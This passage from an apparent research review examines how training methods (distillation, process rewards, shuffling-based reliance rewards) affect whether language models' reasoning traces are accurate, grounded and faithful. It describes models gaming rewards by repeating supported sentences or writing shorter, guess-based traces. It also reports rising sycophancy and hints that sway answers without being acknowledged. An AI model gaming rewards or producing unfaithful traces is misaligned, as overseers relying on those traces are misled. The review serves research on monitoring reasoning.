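Related training methods also have mixed effects. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* trained Qwen3-4B on its own traces that ended in correct answers. Accuracy on MATH rose from 75.7% to 78.2%, but so did unfaithfulness over the whole trace, from 0.173 to 0.198. On a harder set of problems, accuracy rose but unfaithfulness hardly changed. In the maze experiments described earlier, reinforcement learning lowered the validity of one model's traces and slightly raised another's.

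Reliance may even increase. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* found that deleting a step from a primary-school maths solution changed the answer about 88% of the time for o4-mini and 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, both trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which the paper calls general-purpose models. These models differ in many ways besides their training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to reinforcement learning. It is also partly circular, because the paper uses Grok-4's behaviour to classify its reasoning mode as not trained this way, while acknowledging that the developer hasn't disclosed the training method.

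### Copying a teacher's reasoning

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B by distillation on traces that the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for medical exam questions. When the model answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer, its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%.

The traces became less accurate. A judge model, Kimi-K2.6, checked one step at a time, with access to the question and the right answer but not the rest of the trace. The share of steps with a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. It also rose, from 22.1% to 37.5%, on the 784 questions that both versions of the model answered correctly, so wrong answers don't explain the increase. On one of these questions, the distilled model treated an impaired ability to dilute urine as an impaired ability to concentrate it.

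Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each found an increase of about 13 percentage points. This supports the direction of the result, although the exact error rates depend on the judge.

The judge in the audit couldn't see earlier steps, so the audit measures whether each step is true, not whether it follows from the steps before it. The traces became less sound, but their inferences may have been as valid as before.

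Jiang and colleagues also cut each model's traces short at successive points to find when it settled on its answer. The distilled model settled after 1.69 steps on average, compared with 1.35 before distillation. The distilled traces average seven steps, so most of the text still comes after the answer has settled. It is therefore too strong to say, as they do, that the later settling point rules out the trace only rationalising an answer the model already has. At most, the model relied slightly more on its trace after distillation, while the trace became less accurate.

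In 4.3% of the training traces, the teacher had seen the right answer and reasoned towards it. Leaving out this small share reduced the average increase in errors from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a sample of 500 questions. Explanations written backwards from an answer may therefore have taught the model to make claims it couldn't support, but they don't account for most of the increase.

Distillation doesn't always make traces less accurate. Mistral-7B started with much lower accuracy, and its error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1% as its answers improved. On school science questions, Qwen3-8B's error rate barely changed. Jiang and colleagues argue that the risk of less accurate traces is greatest when a short answer leaves many claims in the explanation unchecked, and when the model is capable enough to imitate an expert's style but lacks the expert's knowledge.

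### Rewarding grounded steps

Developers can instead reward the trace directly. Pham and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models either with a reward for the answer alone or with an additional reward from a process reward model (PRM) that checks each step against the supplied text. The table shows the percentage of steps that a judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, labeled as grounded.

| Model size | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards |
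|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Answer rewards alone reduced groundedness in two of the three models. Adding the step reward raised groundedness in all three and gave the best answers at every model size. For example, it raised the smallest model's answer score on logic questions from 53.5 to 56.0.

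However, Qwen3.5-27B had also helped label the PRM's training data, so the models may partly have learned to score well with this judge. A second judge, Gemma-4-31B, gave similar results, but another Gemma model had also supplied labels.

Pham and colleagues call this score "faithfulness". Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), who also trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, use the same word in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. Both groups mean agreement with the documents, not with the model's computation.

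Nie and colleagues used a checker to reward each sentence that the documents supported, so models could earn the reward by writing correct sentences that added nothing. In the triangle problem, a model could keep repeating "The legs are 5 cm and 12 cm." Each repetition would be grounded and valid but have no utility.

To discourage this, they penalized supported sentences that closely resembled an earlier one, and increased the penalty each time the model returned to the same point. This helped only a little. Without the penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's share of grounded answers fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, and its answer score fell from 62.3 to 61.1. Removing a separate penalty for repeated phrases had a larger effect, lowering these figures to 74.1% and 54.7.

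The full method also improved the traces. On questions about news articles, it cut the share of ungrounded sentences in traces with right answers from 21.0% to 7.5%. Rewarding only right answers made the traces less grounded, even though the answers became more grounded.

An ungrounded sentence can reveal a misreading even when the answer is right. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 turn such sentences into new questions about the same articles, and the untrained DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them. That figure overstates the typical risk because they chose the question with the most errors from each group of five. Still, it suggests that some ungrounded sentences reflect what the model would say when asked other questions about the article.

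### Rewarding reliance

A developer who wants the answer to depend on the trace can reward that dependence too. Yu and colleagues do this by shuffling the steps. Their CRoS reward is based on

log P(answer | steps in order) − average of log P(answer | shuffled steps).

If shuffling the triangle trace lowers the probability of "30" from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is the difference in log probability, log 3, or about 1.1. The training method ranks the right answers to a question by this score and rewards the higher-ranked ones more. The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the score measures how much the original model depends on the order of the steps. The trained model may use the steps differently.

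They compared this reward with rewards based on deleting part of the trace or inserting mistakes into it. In the table, "correct reasoning" means that both the reasoning and the answer were correct.

| Training | Right answers | Correct reasoning | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 15.3% | 20.2% |
| Answer reward | 44.2% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Answer reward + truncation | 33.6% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
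| Answer reward + inserted mistakes | 41.4% | 17.3% | 16.1% |
| Answer reward + shuffling (CRoS) | 45.8% | 19.4% | 34.0% |

A model can earn more of the truncation reward by writing a less informative trace and guessing more, which makes its answer more sensitive to missing text. Traces averaged 350 tokens under this reward, compared with 1,890 under the answer reward, and only 27% explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% under CRoS. The reward based on inserted mistakes discouraged self-correction, because a model that fixes a planted mistake keeps its original answer and loses the reward.

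CRoS improved accuracy and made the model much more likely to acknowledge hints. But the share of right answers that had correct reasoning stayed at about 42%, so there is no sign that reasoning improved beyond the gain in accuracy.

CRoS also raised the model's sycophancy rate to 21.8%, from 13.9% under the answer reward. If the sycophancy and hint tests cover comparable cases, hints changed the answer without acknowledgement in roughly 14% of cases under CRoS and 11% under the answer reward. An overseer could therefore see hints acknowledged more often and still miss a larger number of the answers they influenced.

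In March 2026, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposed two ways to reward a model when deleting a random step changes its answer. One of them, LC-CoSR, adds a limit meant to stop reliance on the steps from falling during training. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 primary-school problems, the average rewards were −0.141 and −0.129, compared with −0.343 for answer rewards alone. These averages are hard to interpret because the methods reward different things, and the comparison has no separate score for validity.

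The limit in LC-CoSR also had no effect, because it requires a measure of reliance to stay above −0.05 and that measure can never be negative. The measure's reported value was 0.0000035, which suggests deleting a step barely changed the model's answer probabilities. The trial therefore gives little reason to think the training made the model rely on its steps.

### Which links have support?

The clearest link is between using a written step and drawing a valid conclusion from it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* trained small arithmetic models on data with different amounts of error. It measured invalid conclusions by how often a wrong intermediate step still led to the right answer, and unused steps by how often the answer stayed the same after the researchers replaced the intermediate step. Both rates were close to zero when the training data had few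 errors, and both rose sharply once the error rate in the intermediate steps passed a threshold.

When a model uses a mistaken step from its written reasoning, its answer follows from what it wrote, provided it applies the right rule to that step. A model that ignores the step can still give the right answer, but that answer doesn't follow from the trace. Relying on the written steps therefore helps make the last inference valid, but it doesn't prevent the earlier mistake.

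The link can also change during training. With some mixtures of errors in the data, the models first learned to use the written step and later to skip it. When the original problem was harder to solve directly, the models kept using the intermediate steps despite more errors in them.

Weaker evidence suggests that larger models don't need steps that play no part in the written argument. When *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* removed all such steps and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Individual answers may still have changed, and the test doesn't show that the models needed the steps that remained.

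The evidence for a link between validity and faithfulness comes mainly from *FaithCoT-Bench*, whose labels partly combine the two. Reliance and faithfulness have no general link, since rewarding reliance raised hint acknowledgement when the reward used shuffling but lowered it when the reward used truncation. Higher accuracy doesn't reliably come with a better trace either. In the medical audit, the model gave more right answers but made more false claims in its reasoning.
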